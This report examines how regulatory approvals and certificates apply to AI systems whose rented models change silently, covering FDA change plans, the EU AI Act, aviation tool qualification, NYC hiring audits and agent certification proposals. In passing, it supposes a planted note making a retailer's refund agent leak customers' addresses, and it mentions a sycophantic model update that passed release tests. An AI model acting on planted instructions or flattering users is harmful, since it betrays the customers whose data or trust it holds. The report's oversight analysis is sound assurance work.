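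The best reply is again to measure from the last version that passed a full test, here March's. Eide and Holt measure distance this way, moving the baseline only when the system is recertified. They also require recertification to cover every failure that prompted it, so the new tests can't omit a known weakness.

The retailer has to compare results with March topic by topic, and even then the 60 scripts will miss changes they were never designed to detect. It is also useful to run a full test after a set number of logged edits, such as every 20, even if no score has moved.

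### What if nobody announces the change?

The retailer can't respond to a change it doesn't know about, and Abraham and Bucknall's scores show that it can't rely on public changelogs to learn about changes. Regular measurements and outside detection can catch some unannounced changes, and retesting by the three-month date limits how long the rest can go untested.

Providers could disclose much more than they do. The host Replicate identifies each deployed version by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester who saves the code can later check that the served version is identical. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the numerical precision at which it serves each model. These examples show the obstacles are at least partly commercial, though a company that keeps its model secret may have more to lose from disclosure than one that hosts open-weight models.

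Contracts can also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. A retailer that checks its own agent is unlikely to be the target of such terms, but it should get written permission to test. The same contract should require advance notice of model changes, prompt notice of changes to filters and serving software, and enough time with both versions to compare them. A small customer that lacks the bargaining power to get all this can still choose a provider with better terms or give the agent less authority over money.

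## How do regulators treat an approved product that keeps changing?

Some regulators approve certain changes in advance, some require a new assessment after a large change, and some set a date on which the old assessment runs out. American medical-device rules let makers get planned changes approved in advance, while New York City's hiring law sets an expiry date. The EU AI Act combines all three methods, and aviation regulators require anyone who wants to reuse an old approval to prove that it still applies. All of these rules are hard to apply to a product that runs on a model someone other than its maker can change.

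Most of these rules wouldn't apply to the retailer's refund agent, because it isn't a medical device or an aircraft tool and doesn't decide who gets a job. So suppose the retailer also buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool's vendor rents the underlying language model from a provider.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually has to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that the maker wants to retrain every few months, so the FDA lets the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan defines a change envelope, which is the set of changes the maker can make while the approval is meant to remain valid.

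The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of each planned change
- the method for developing, testing and introducing it
- an assessment of its impact

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can make the changes described in the plan without another submission. The agency first finalised its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025.

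A hypothetical company makes software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and it plans to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner. Its plan requires a test on 1,000 scans not used in training, and the new version must catch at least 92% of strokes on every brand. The impact assessment includes the risk that retraining could make the software worse on older scanners, which the test would reveal. The company can release the new version if it catches 94% on every brand, but the approved version stays in use if the new one catches only 91% on one of the older brands. Because the 92% minimum is fixed, small losses over successive updates can't add up to a result below it.

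Caption Guidance, software that guides users through taking ultrasound images of the heart, has such a plan. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, and the agency's 2021 action plan for AI medical software highlighted the maker's use of a change control plan. These plans are best suited to makers like this one, which had trained the model itself and could decide when to release a new version.

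A plan sets the pass mark before anyone has a commercial reason to release a particular update. This is an advantage over judging each change after the company has paid for it. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Under that law, the maker of a later device can claim equivalence to the version the FDA reviewed, but not to a version changed under a plan.

The main weakness is that the maker tests each new version and decides whether it has passed. The FDA reviews the method in advance, but not each result before release. A plan also covers only changes the maker can foresee and describe, so any other change falls under the ordinary rules.

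### The EU AI Act: a new assessment after a substantial modification

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the rules on substantial modification or on how long certificates remain valid.

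Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. (The Act calls the vendor the "provider", but this report uses that word for the company that supplies the model.) A later change is a substantial modification if the assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

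The Act's explanatory text sets a slightly lower bar than its definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* includes changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, while the definition requires that the change actually affect compliance. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a vendor would probably rely on the definition. Either way, the vendor would need to run some tests to tell whether compliance has changed.

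Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the vendor fixed them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so replacing one model with another doesn't obviously qualify. The vendor could still argue that the replacement wasn't substantial because the original assessment had planned for it.

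This approach resembles the FDA's but can involve much less outside scrutiny. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently come under outside assessment bodies. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product, so it can both define the range of allowed changes and decide whether a change falls within it.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, uses a retailer's hiring tool to show how hard it is to draw the line. The vendor had the tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

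| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to judge staff for promotion, and adds performance reviews and video analysis | Probably, if the assessment didn't anticipate it |
| The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear, even though results may shift between demographic groups |
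| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the language model with a newer one | Depends largely on what the assessment anticipated |

The answer matters to the retailer because a customer that substantially modifies a system becomes the legal provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. A vendor can reduce this risk for its customers by assessing a wide range of uses at the start, or save money by assessing a narrow range and leaving customers to deal with other uses.

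CERRE wants the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees parts of the Act, to publish examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. It suggests criteria such as whether a new function creates a new risk or whether a change significantly affects accuracy, bias or robustness. Similar lists already exist for medical-device software. It recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime, which would suit the technology companies that support CERRE's work, including Apple and Microsoft. But it also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, and notes the extra cost of doing so.

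When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules allows the manufacturer to reuse old tests and documents for anything the modification didn't affect. This resembles Reynolds's approach to deciding which evidence is still valid after a change, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to know what the change affected.

### When an approved update disrupts another system

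Both kinds of change envelope cover one product at a time. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The alarms are less sensitive for low-risk patients, so that nurses aren't overwhelmed by false alarms.

The vendor of the risk system then recalibrates it on newer patient records, under a plan agreed in advance. The update makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a "low" risk score now describes a somewhat different group of patients from the group the ward system's maker tested its alarms on. The alarms may therefore miss more emergencies, even though the ward system itself has not changed.

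No single vendor has made a substantial modification, so each approval could continue. Only the hospital can see all the systems together, and it would need to test the whole chain after the update. A plan for the risk system could help by requiring its vendor to warn anyone whose software uses the scores.

### How long an EU certificate lasts

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates from outside assessment bodies to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses in Annex III. The vendor can ask to renew a certificate for further periods of the same length, subject to reassessment. A substantial modification can require a new assessment sooner.

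If a rented model changed at the average rate of suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, it would have about a 3% chance of going four years without a change. Most of those changes may have been harmless, and the biometric systems that need these certificates may not use rented language models at all. Still, a four-year limit offers little protection unless somebody notices the changes that happen before it expires.

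A hiring tool that its vendor assessed internally has no such certificate, so the four-year limit doesn't apply. The assessment stays valid until the tool undergoes a substantial modification, however many years pass. The vendor must monitor the tool after sale, and the authorities can investigate.

The European Union's amended rules are even more lenient toward older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recital in the original Act treats a "significant" change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The exemption gives the vendor of an old hiring tool a reason to avoid changing it, or to describe an upgrade as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

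Vendors also have few detailed standards to measure their systems against. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the Act's harmonised standards, the one on how companies manage quality. A vendor that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but it can't yet use one to decide how large a fall in accuracy is acceptable.

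### When the model supplier makes the change

Suppose in June 2028 the model provider points the vendor's alias to a new model. The hiring tool starts to rank applicants differently, although neither the retailer nor the vendor has changed anything. The vendor is responsible for the tool's compliance, so it must determine whether the change is substantial. The retailer must monitor the tool and report risks, but it doesn't become the legal provider merely because a supplier changed something.

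Under the Act, any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. Read literally, this rule could make a model company that updated one alias responsible for hundreds of hiring tools it had never heard of, which legislators probably didn't intend. CERRE asks how changes to a general-purpose model should affect the systems built on it, but the Act doesn't make this clear.

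The vendor's more immediate problem is learning that a supplier has modified its product. According to CERRE, the Act largely leaves open how companies in a supply chain should tell one another about modifications. The 2026 amendments help somewhat. The Act already required a written agreement between the vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The amendments explicitly add suppliers of AI models to that rule and make breaches subject to fines.

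Any such agreement should arguably require notice of model changes, because without it the vendor can't judge whether a substantial modification has occurred. But the rule doesn't mention notice or say how far ahead it must be given. A large model provider could offer every customer standard terms with a promise to update its changelog, and a small vendor would have to decide whether that was enough.

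If the retailer modifies the tool so much that the retailer becomes its legal provider, the original vendor has a separate duty to give the retailer technical documentation, information about known failures and targeted access for testing. The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is useful to sellers of general-purpose assistants, who might otherwise owe help to customers who turn the assistants into hiring tools. CERRE notes that these sellers might still owe help under the rule on written agreements, which has no such exception.

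### Aviation: proving that an old approval still applies

Aircraft makers use software tools to build and check other software. A tool might run thousands of tests on a flight-control program and report which passed. If engineers rely on that report without checking it, a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the aircraft. DO-330, an aviation standard, sets out how to qualify such a tool, or show that it is dependable enough for the job. Engineers don't need to qualify a tool if they verify its output by other means.

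Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises what happens when a company wants to use a qualified tool again:

| What has changed | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing, including the version, the requirements, the records, the environment and the level of assurance | Reuse the old qualification |
| Only the environment in which the tool runs | Show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply |
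| The tool itself | Analyse the effects of the change and requalify whatever it affects |

The size of a change to a test tool matters less than whether it affects how the tool's output supports a safety objective. If a new version only changes the colours in the tool's report, the analysis should be short. But if the new version starts to count skipped tests as passes, the report no longer supports the objective, even if the edit was only one line.

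DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, ties a tool's qualification to the particular system under certification. The qualification remains valid throughout that project if nothing changes. To use the tool on another aircraft, the company has to make the case again, though the old qualification may provide most of the evidence. Zietsman is right that the burden of proof is on the applicant, but describing the default as invalidation makes the process sound more like an expiry date than it is. He is also promoting PromptQ, his own framework for writing instructions to AI systems, and presents the aviation rules as an analogy for it.

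The approach is attractive for rented models because missing information counts against the applicant. A vendor that doesn't know whether its model has changed would have to produce new evidence or stop relying on the old result.

The approach also becomes hard to use here, because the vendor can't inspect the provider's machines and so could rarely prove that nothing had changed. It also couldn't easily analyse the effects of a change that the provider won't describe. Under traditional aviation methods, engineers must also trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network. Zietsman quotes a report on neural networks in aviation that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, had set a target of December 2026 for its first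 AI standard.

### New York City: a new audit every year

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

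For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out an impact ratio for each sex, race or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If the retailer's tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so even a very low ratio doesn't by itself stop the retailer from using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit is meant to inform the public and doesn't certify that the tool is fair.

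The date is easy to apply but doesn't depend on whether the tool has changed. Suppose the auditor finishes on 2 March and the vendor replaces the model on 10 April. The retailer can rely on the old audit for nearly 11 more months, although the published ratios describe a model it no longer uses. A retailer whose tool hasn't changed must still pay for a new audit the following March. The auditor can sometimes use past data from other employers with the same tool, so the ratios may not describe the retailer's own applicants even on the first day.

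Compliance seems to have been low. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. We can't tell from these counts how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer first judges whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that it doesn't apply, or has no such tool.

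New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A yearly deadline has little effect if officials don't know which companies must meet it. Boiler inspectors had an easier task because boilers are hard to hide and their owners can't argue that the rules don't apply to them.

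These findings are about missing audits and weak enforcement, so they don't show whether a year is too long. Facchini's repeated audit is better evidence on that question, because three of its four models were no longer available to the auditor a year later.

### Who has to notice?

| Approach | Who must notice the change | Who decides whether it matters | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
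| FDA change control plan | The maker | The FDA in advance for planned changes; the maker first for others | The approval continues |
| EU AI Act | Usually the vendor | The vendor first, or an assessment body if it issued a certificate | The assessment continues, but a certificate eventually expires |
| DO-330 | The company that wants to reuse the tool | That company, subject to the aviation authority | The company can't claim the old qualification for a new use |
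| New York City | Nobody | Nobody | The audit lasts for a year, then expires |

The FDA and the EU let the company judge first whether an unplanned change is important, though the company may lose time and money if it says yes. Even a company that judges honestly may lean towards calling the change unimportant. Under DO-330 the company has the same incentive, but it must present evidence to an authority before it can rely on the old result. New York requires no such judgement because it disregards every change until the year is up.

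The default matters most when nobody knows whether the tool has changed. Suppose the vendor's monitor raises an alarm, the provider refuses to comment, and tests of the hiring tool are inconclusive. Under the EU rules, the vendor could reasonably decide that it has no proof of a substantial modification and carry on. Under a rule like DO-330, the same uncertainty would prevent it from relying on the old assessment.

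### When the maker doesn't control the model

A change control plan can work with a rented model if the product's maker decides when each new version goes into use. The vendor of the hiring tool could choose a snapshot and plan to move to the provider's next one only after it has passed a fixed set of tests. The plan could set out the tests, the pass marks and what the vendor would do if the model failed, but not how the new model would differ inside, so a regulator would have to accept a plan based mainly on the model's behaviour.

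This arrangement also requires enough time to test the new model before the provider retires the old snapshot. If the tests and review take 10 weeks and the provider gives 60 days' notice, the vendor would be 10 days short even if it started at once. It would have to suspend the tool or run it on a model it hadn't finished testing. Some providers give no notice, so a vendor should begin testing each likely successor when it appears.

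If the vendor uses an alias, the plan fails completely, because the new model may be in use before the vendor can test it. A snapshot doesn't rule out silent changes to the provider's serving software either. The EU's approach has the same problem, since the vendor can't assess a modification it hasn't noticed. New York's rule at least requires a new review even if the vendor isn't told of a change, but at the average rate of suspected changes, the model will probably have changed at least once before that review.

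The aviation default works best in this situation because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the change. It would be too strict, though, if a regulator demanded proof that the served model was identical to the tested one. Outsiders can't confirm this at any of the companies Abraham and Bucknall scored, so almost every product built on those companies' models would immediately lose its approval.

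A workable version would accept weaker evidence, provided the vendor kept supplying it. The vendor might have to use a model snapshot, have a contract that requires notice of changes, and regularly pass a fixed set of tests on the complete tool. A vendor that could no longer show these things could not rely on the old result until it retested the tool. A change control plan could cover the move to each new snapshot, and an expiry date could limit the damage from changes the checks missed. No regulator described here combines the rules this way, and the cost would fall hardest on small vendors.

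The AI Office could move in this direction through its guidance on substantial modification, for example by explaining what a vendor should do when its supplier won't disclose a change. For a hiring tool, retesting within a few weeks might be enough. The stricter default seems right for a device that helps a doctor decide on treatment, and a maker that can't control when the model changes should probably use a different one.

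## Can a certificate attach to a system that keeps changing?

A certificate can attach to a changing system if it states what has to stay the same and lapses when that changes. Certifiers and researchers offer four things to certify, each of which supports a different conclusion: a frozen configuration, a change envelope (the range of changes allowed), an organisation's process for managing its AI, and a status that somebody keeps up to date.

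| What the certificate covers | What a reader can believe | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen configuration | This exact system produced these results on these dates | Any change that could affect the results |
| A change envelope | An update altered few decisions outside the area its developer had declared | Another update, or a different mix of inputs |
| The organisation's process | The organisation has working rules for testing and changing its AI | A serious failure to follow those rules |
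| A live status | The conditions behind the last test still held at the last check | A failed or missed check |

### A frozen configuration

An AI assurance lab at UMass Chan Medical School evaluates AI tools for people learning medicine. The school's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* limits the lab's findings to the version and configuration it evaluated. A new model version or material changes to the prompts, retrieval sources, safety controls, intended use or group of learners may require a reassessment. The lab decides whether a limited reassessment is enough. The vendor can correct factual errors in the draft report but has no control over the clinical ratings.

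The lab chose its 25 scenarios deliberately rather than at random, so the results can't show how often a tool fails in ordinary use. Even if a tool passed all 25 scenarios in a random sample, its true failure rate could be as high as 11%. The lab states that its assessment is not a certification and gives no assurance of future performance. The assessment describes only what happened on the evaluation dates, so it will still be true in five years.

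Freezing a system can make it less safe. Suppose someone discovers that a planted note makes the retailer's agent reveal other customers' addresses. Fixing the fault would end the certificate, so the retailer has a reason to delay the fix. A certifier can remove most of that incentive by letting the retailer install an urgent fix immediately. The certifier would suspend the certificate and restore it after a short regression test, so the retailer would lose it for a few days instead of paying for a full assessment.

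Model retirement is harder to address. Facchini's providers gave between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model, so a certifier can't promise a customer that a frozen configuration will last a year. The certificate should therefore end on its normal expiry date or the snapshot's retirement date, whichever comes first.

### Is the tested system the one in use?

A certificate for a frozen configuration doesn't apply if the company runs a different one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, recommends that auditors check that the system they evaluated matches the one in use, including its configuration and context.

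For the parts the retailer controls, a tester can do this with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one comma produces a different code.

1. On the day of the test, the tester calculates hashes of the system prompt, tool descriptions, filter settings and help-centre articles.
2. The tester records them with the snapshot's name and the model settings, and signs the record digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
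3. The retailer gives the live agent a digital credential that points to the signed record.
4. Anyone with access to the live files can recalculate the hashes and compare them. An outside company that deals with the agent can check the credential, the signature and the expiry date.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank could use such a credential. When the bank's agent contacts a payments platform, the platform looks up the signed record to confirm which agent is calling and what it may do.

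The method can't prove which model the provider is running, because the retailer can record the snapshot's name but can't hash weights it has no access to. Secure chips could prove it, but none of the companies Abraham and Bucknall scored offers outsiders such proof. Until one does, the tester can collect a reference set of replies on the day of the test, using log probabilities or border inputs, and compare the endpoint's replies with it every week. An accurate certificate would list the retailer's own files as verified, and the model as promised by the provider and spot-checked.

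### Declaring in advance what an update will change

A change envelope lets a certificate survive an update. The FDA's change control plans do this for medical devices, but a regulator also needs evidence that the update changed only what the maker intended. Usama and Qadir propose a way to measure it:

1. Before training, the developer defines the inputs on which the update should change decisions, such as medical questions. The definition can be a rule, a written description that a fixed AI judge applies, or a score with a fixed cut-off.
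2. The developer publishes a hash of the definition. Without this step, it could wait to see what had changed and then draw the boundary around it.
3. After training, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, none of which anybody used to train or choose the update.
4. The operator sets aside the inputs inside the declared area. Among the rest, the share on which the two versions decide differently is the leakage.
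5. The operator certifies the update once the upper limit on its leakage falls to a stated tolerance, such as 5%.

The method only compares two versions, so nobody has to judge which answers are correct. If the true leakage exceeds the tolerance, the chance of certifying the update anyway is at most 5%, no matter how often the operator checks the running total. This guarantee assumes the inputs are a random sample of the system's real traffic.

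If no decision changes in t inputs, the upper limit on leakage is at most

ln((t + 1) / 0.05) / t

which falls to 5% after 162 inputs. The rule of three would need only about 60. Most of the extra inputs are the price of being able to settle on a tolerance afterwards. If the operator fixes the tolerance in advance, a different test needs only about 72 inputs, and the operator can still check it at any time.

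A limit on the total number of changed decisions wouldn't work, because a useful update is supposed to change some. If the declared area makes up a share m of all inputs, then

total change = m × change inside the area + (1 − m) × leakage

Suppose the retailer rewrites its policy on returned electronics, which account for 10% of conversations, and the new policy changes 80% of those decisions. The total change is then 8% even with no leakage to other conversations, so a 5% limit on total change would reject an update that worked exactly as intended. The developer also has to report m, the share of inputs the area covers, because an area that covers every input has no leakage by definition.

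### Did ordinary updates earn the certificate?

Usama and Qadir tried this on models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly using multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. The updates in the table taught a model to answer medical questions, answer legal questions, or label science and technology news as "Business". "Anchored" training, explained below, is meant to reduce leakage.

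| Model and update | Changed decisions that were inside the declared area | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, anchored training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 34% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, legal | 24% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | 10% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 25% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 22% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 8% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

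None of the six earned a certificate with ordinary training, even at a tolerance of 5%. For each one, between 66% and 92% of the decisions it changed were outside the area it was meant to affect.

The news update shows how this can happen. The training questions always listed their options in the same order, with science and technology as D and business as C. The model partly learned to pick the letter C. When its answers to unrelated questions changed, more than 80% of them changed to C. Shuffling the options in training reduced leakage to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama, which was still too high to certify.

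An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss such changes. After the medical update to Qwen, 7.7% of answers outside medicine switched between right and wrong, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed how far the update had moved the model's answer probabilities on inputs outside the declared area. Training more gently, mixing in old examples and several other common remedies either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Anchoring targets those probabilities directly, by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

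total loss = loss on the new task + β × KL(old model, new model)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over questions that don't need correct answers, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The questions must have the same format as those in actual use. A penalty based on general chat text barely helped.

With a suitable β, all six updates received a certificate at 5% after 200 to 1,750 questions. After retraining, all six received one again on questions that Usama and Qadir had held back until the end. Anchored training improved Qwen's medical accuracy slightly less than ordinary training did, by 1.5 to 2.2 points compared with 2.8.

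Some updates passed without anchoring, most clearly reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers, which had leakage of 0.8% to 3.4% on the multiple-choice questions. But on the larger models, this training changed the substance of about one in ten short written answers to unrelated questions, roughly twice the rate from rerunning the old model. On open-ended chat, no update qualified for a certificate at 5% or even 10%.

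The retailer can't retrain a rented model this way. But when it edits its prompt, it can measure leakage in the agent's refund decisions, because the calculation needs only the decisions of the agent's old and new versions.

A tolerance of 5% is too loose for serious failures. Over 10,000 conversations outside the declared area, it would allow 500 changed decisions, and the certificate doesn't show whether they changed for the better. Under the carry-over bound, a failure rate limited to 0.1% could rise to 5.1%. An average can also hide large changes within one topic. One anchored update, which taught Qwen a set of altered facts, leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the answers to questions about closely related facts.

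Usama and Qadir propose certifying important groups of inputs separately and using ordinary tests, with known right answers, inside the declared area. This addresses problems concentrated in those groups, but claims about rare failures still need fresh tests. A change envelope is good evidence that an update stayed roughly within the limits its developer intended, but much weaker evidence that the product is safe.

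### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage its AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certifier assesses this management system. Hsu and colleagues call the standard the closest existing regime to certifiability, but note that it does not cover how any particular agent behaves.

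A certificate typically lasts three years, according to Sprinto's *Certification Frequency*. The organisation has to pass a surveillance audit every year and a recertification audit at the end. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if a surveillance audit finds serious or uncorrected failures. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers, also covers special audits, according to iTeh Standards.

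The retailer could replace its model, rewrite its prompt and raise its refund limit without losing this certificate, provided it followed its own rules each time. That makes process certification the easiest of the four to keep valid, but it also means that a reader learns very little about today's agent. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, set out the reasoning that a reader would need in order to learn more:

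1. The organisation follows this framework.
2. No system that follows this framework poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Therefore this system's risk is acceptable.

A process certificate supports only the first step. The second step would be a remarkable claim about any framework, and there is reason to doubt it because the sycophantic GPT-4o update got through OpenAI's release tests.

A process certificate is still useful because the other kinds of certificate depend on someone recording changes and ordering new tests. A surveillance auditor could pick ten changes at random from the retailer's log and check whether each one got the test it required. If the retailer had skipped the test for a fifth of its changes, the auditor would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one skipped test. The auditor would also need to compare the log with the live files, because the sample can't include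 unlogged changes. A buyer can reasonably treat the certificate as a reason to trust the retailer's records, and then ask to see the agent's latest results.

### A status that somebody keeps current

Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to remain valid only while their assumptions hold. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the system. It would also define which changes count as material. When one of them occurs, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review is complete.

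How often auditors check something would depend on how quickly it changes. They might examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification, such as how large a change in capability must be. AI auditors lack the established thresholds that financial auditors have for what counts as material. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing certificates, because one certifier might downgrade a system after a change that another ignored. It is less serious for a single certificate, because the retailer and its certifier can write down their own triggers and a buyer can read them.

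A more practical worry is that the monitor could stop working and the status would stay "valid" because nobody was looking. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the certificate should lapse after a set number of days unless somebody renews it with fresh information. The retailer's status, for example, could lapse after a week without a recorded check of the endpoint. This wouldn't catch a change that the check couldn't detect, so the certificate also needs a final expiry date.

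Cost limits who can use the full proposal. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even their basic level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They designed the proposal for the leading AI developers. The retailer, whose full test costs $20,000 in the earlier example, would need something much simpler. Several of the team work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing.

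A downgrade also has to change what the system is allowed to do, or customers will carry on as before. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes automatically reducing an agent's permissions when the evidence for them lapses. For example, suppose a trading agent queues an order under version 41 of its permissions. Before the order goes out, a market disruption invalidates the evidence behind the agent's trading limit, and version 42 takes effect with narrower permissions. The software that submits orders then rejects the queued order, even though it was allowed when the agent queued it. Shajari has tested this only in simulated trading.

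The retailer could apply the same idea to refunds. While the certificate is suspended, the agent could keep answering questions, but an employee would have to approve every payment, including those already waiting.

### Safety cases that change with the system

Lee and colleagues propose a living safety case, which the developer revises with every update. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after the latest update, and it needs four kinds of support:

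- The developer followed a formal procedure for making the change and could reverse it.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests compared with the old one.
- Safety measurements from actual use stay within limits set in advance.
- A record shows who checked and approved the revised case.

This is more informative than a live status because it shows readers why the developer thinks the claim still holds. If an update undermines one piece of evidence, the developer can replace that piece and keep the rest.

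The statistical condition needs tightening because a small test can easily miss a decline. Suppose the old agent failed none of the retailer's 60 conversations and the new one fails five. A two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.057, so the decline isn't significant at the usual 5% level, even though the observed failure rate rose from zero to 8%. The retailer should instead have to show that any increase in the failure rate is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues use that approach elsewhere to compare an AI system with human reviewers.

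Their case study of a government system that evaluates tenders uses this other comparison, so it doesn't show whether a developer could keep a living safety case up to date through a year of frequent changes.

### Profiles that expire after a month

Hsu and colleagues' agent reliability profiles combine a frozen configuration with an expiry date and a list of changes that end the claim. MLCommons, a non-profit group known for its AI benchmarks, sponsors the work, and its lead author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. One of their examples is a coding agent that proposes changes to a bank's software:

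| Part of the profile | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| How much it does alone | Multi-step work, but a person must approve any change to the main code |
| Where it works | Internal software development |
| What it may do | Read code, run tests, draft code and propose changes |
| What it may not do | Put code into use, change access controls or read passwords |
| What contains it | Human approval, limited access and complete logs |
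| How long the claim lasts | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls |

Changes that ordinarily void a profile include a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a model or software change that can alter tested behaviour. The bank can assert the profile based on its own documents, run its own tests on the agent, or have an independent assessor test it. The profile's overall level of support is that of its weakest part. An agent that fails a critical safety requirement can't get a profile, however good its average performance.

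People can also void the claim without changing the software. If a profile depends on human approval and reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent is in effect working with less supervision than the profile states. To detect this, Hsu and colleagues would check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and would sometimes insert a deliberately wrong proposal to see whether reviewers catch it. The retailer's staff could also start approving by reflex the suspicious refunds that the filter holds for them.

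A one-month limit is reasonable for a rented model. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues found, an endpoint has about a 93% chance of going a month without a suspected change. But monthly renewal would be a lot of work for a bank with a thousand agents. Hsu and colleagues propose letting agents built on a shared platform inherit evidence about the platform's controls, and generating the simplest profiles largely automatically. However, a breach of the platform's controls would void every profile that relied on them.

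The profiles are still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues circulated them as a working draft in September 2026 and listed as an open question which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only limited retesting.

### What certifiers and insurers offer now

Companies can already get AI agents certified under AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025. A certificate lasts 12 months, but keeping it requires technical testing at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The audit firm Schellman says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. BSI, the British standards body, also offers certification, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

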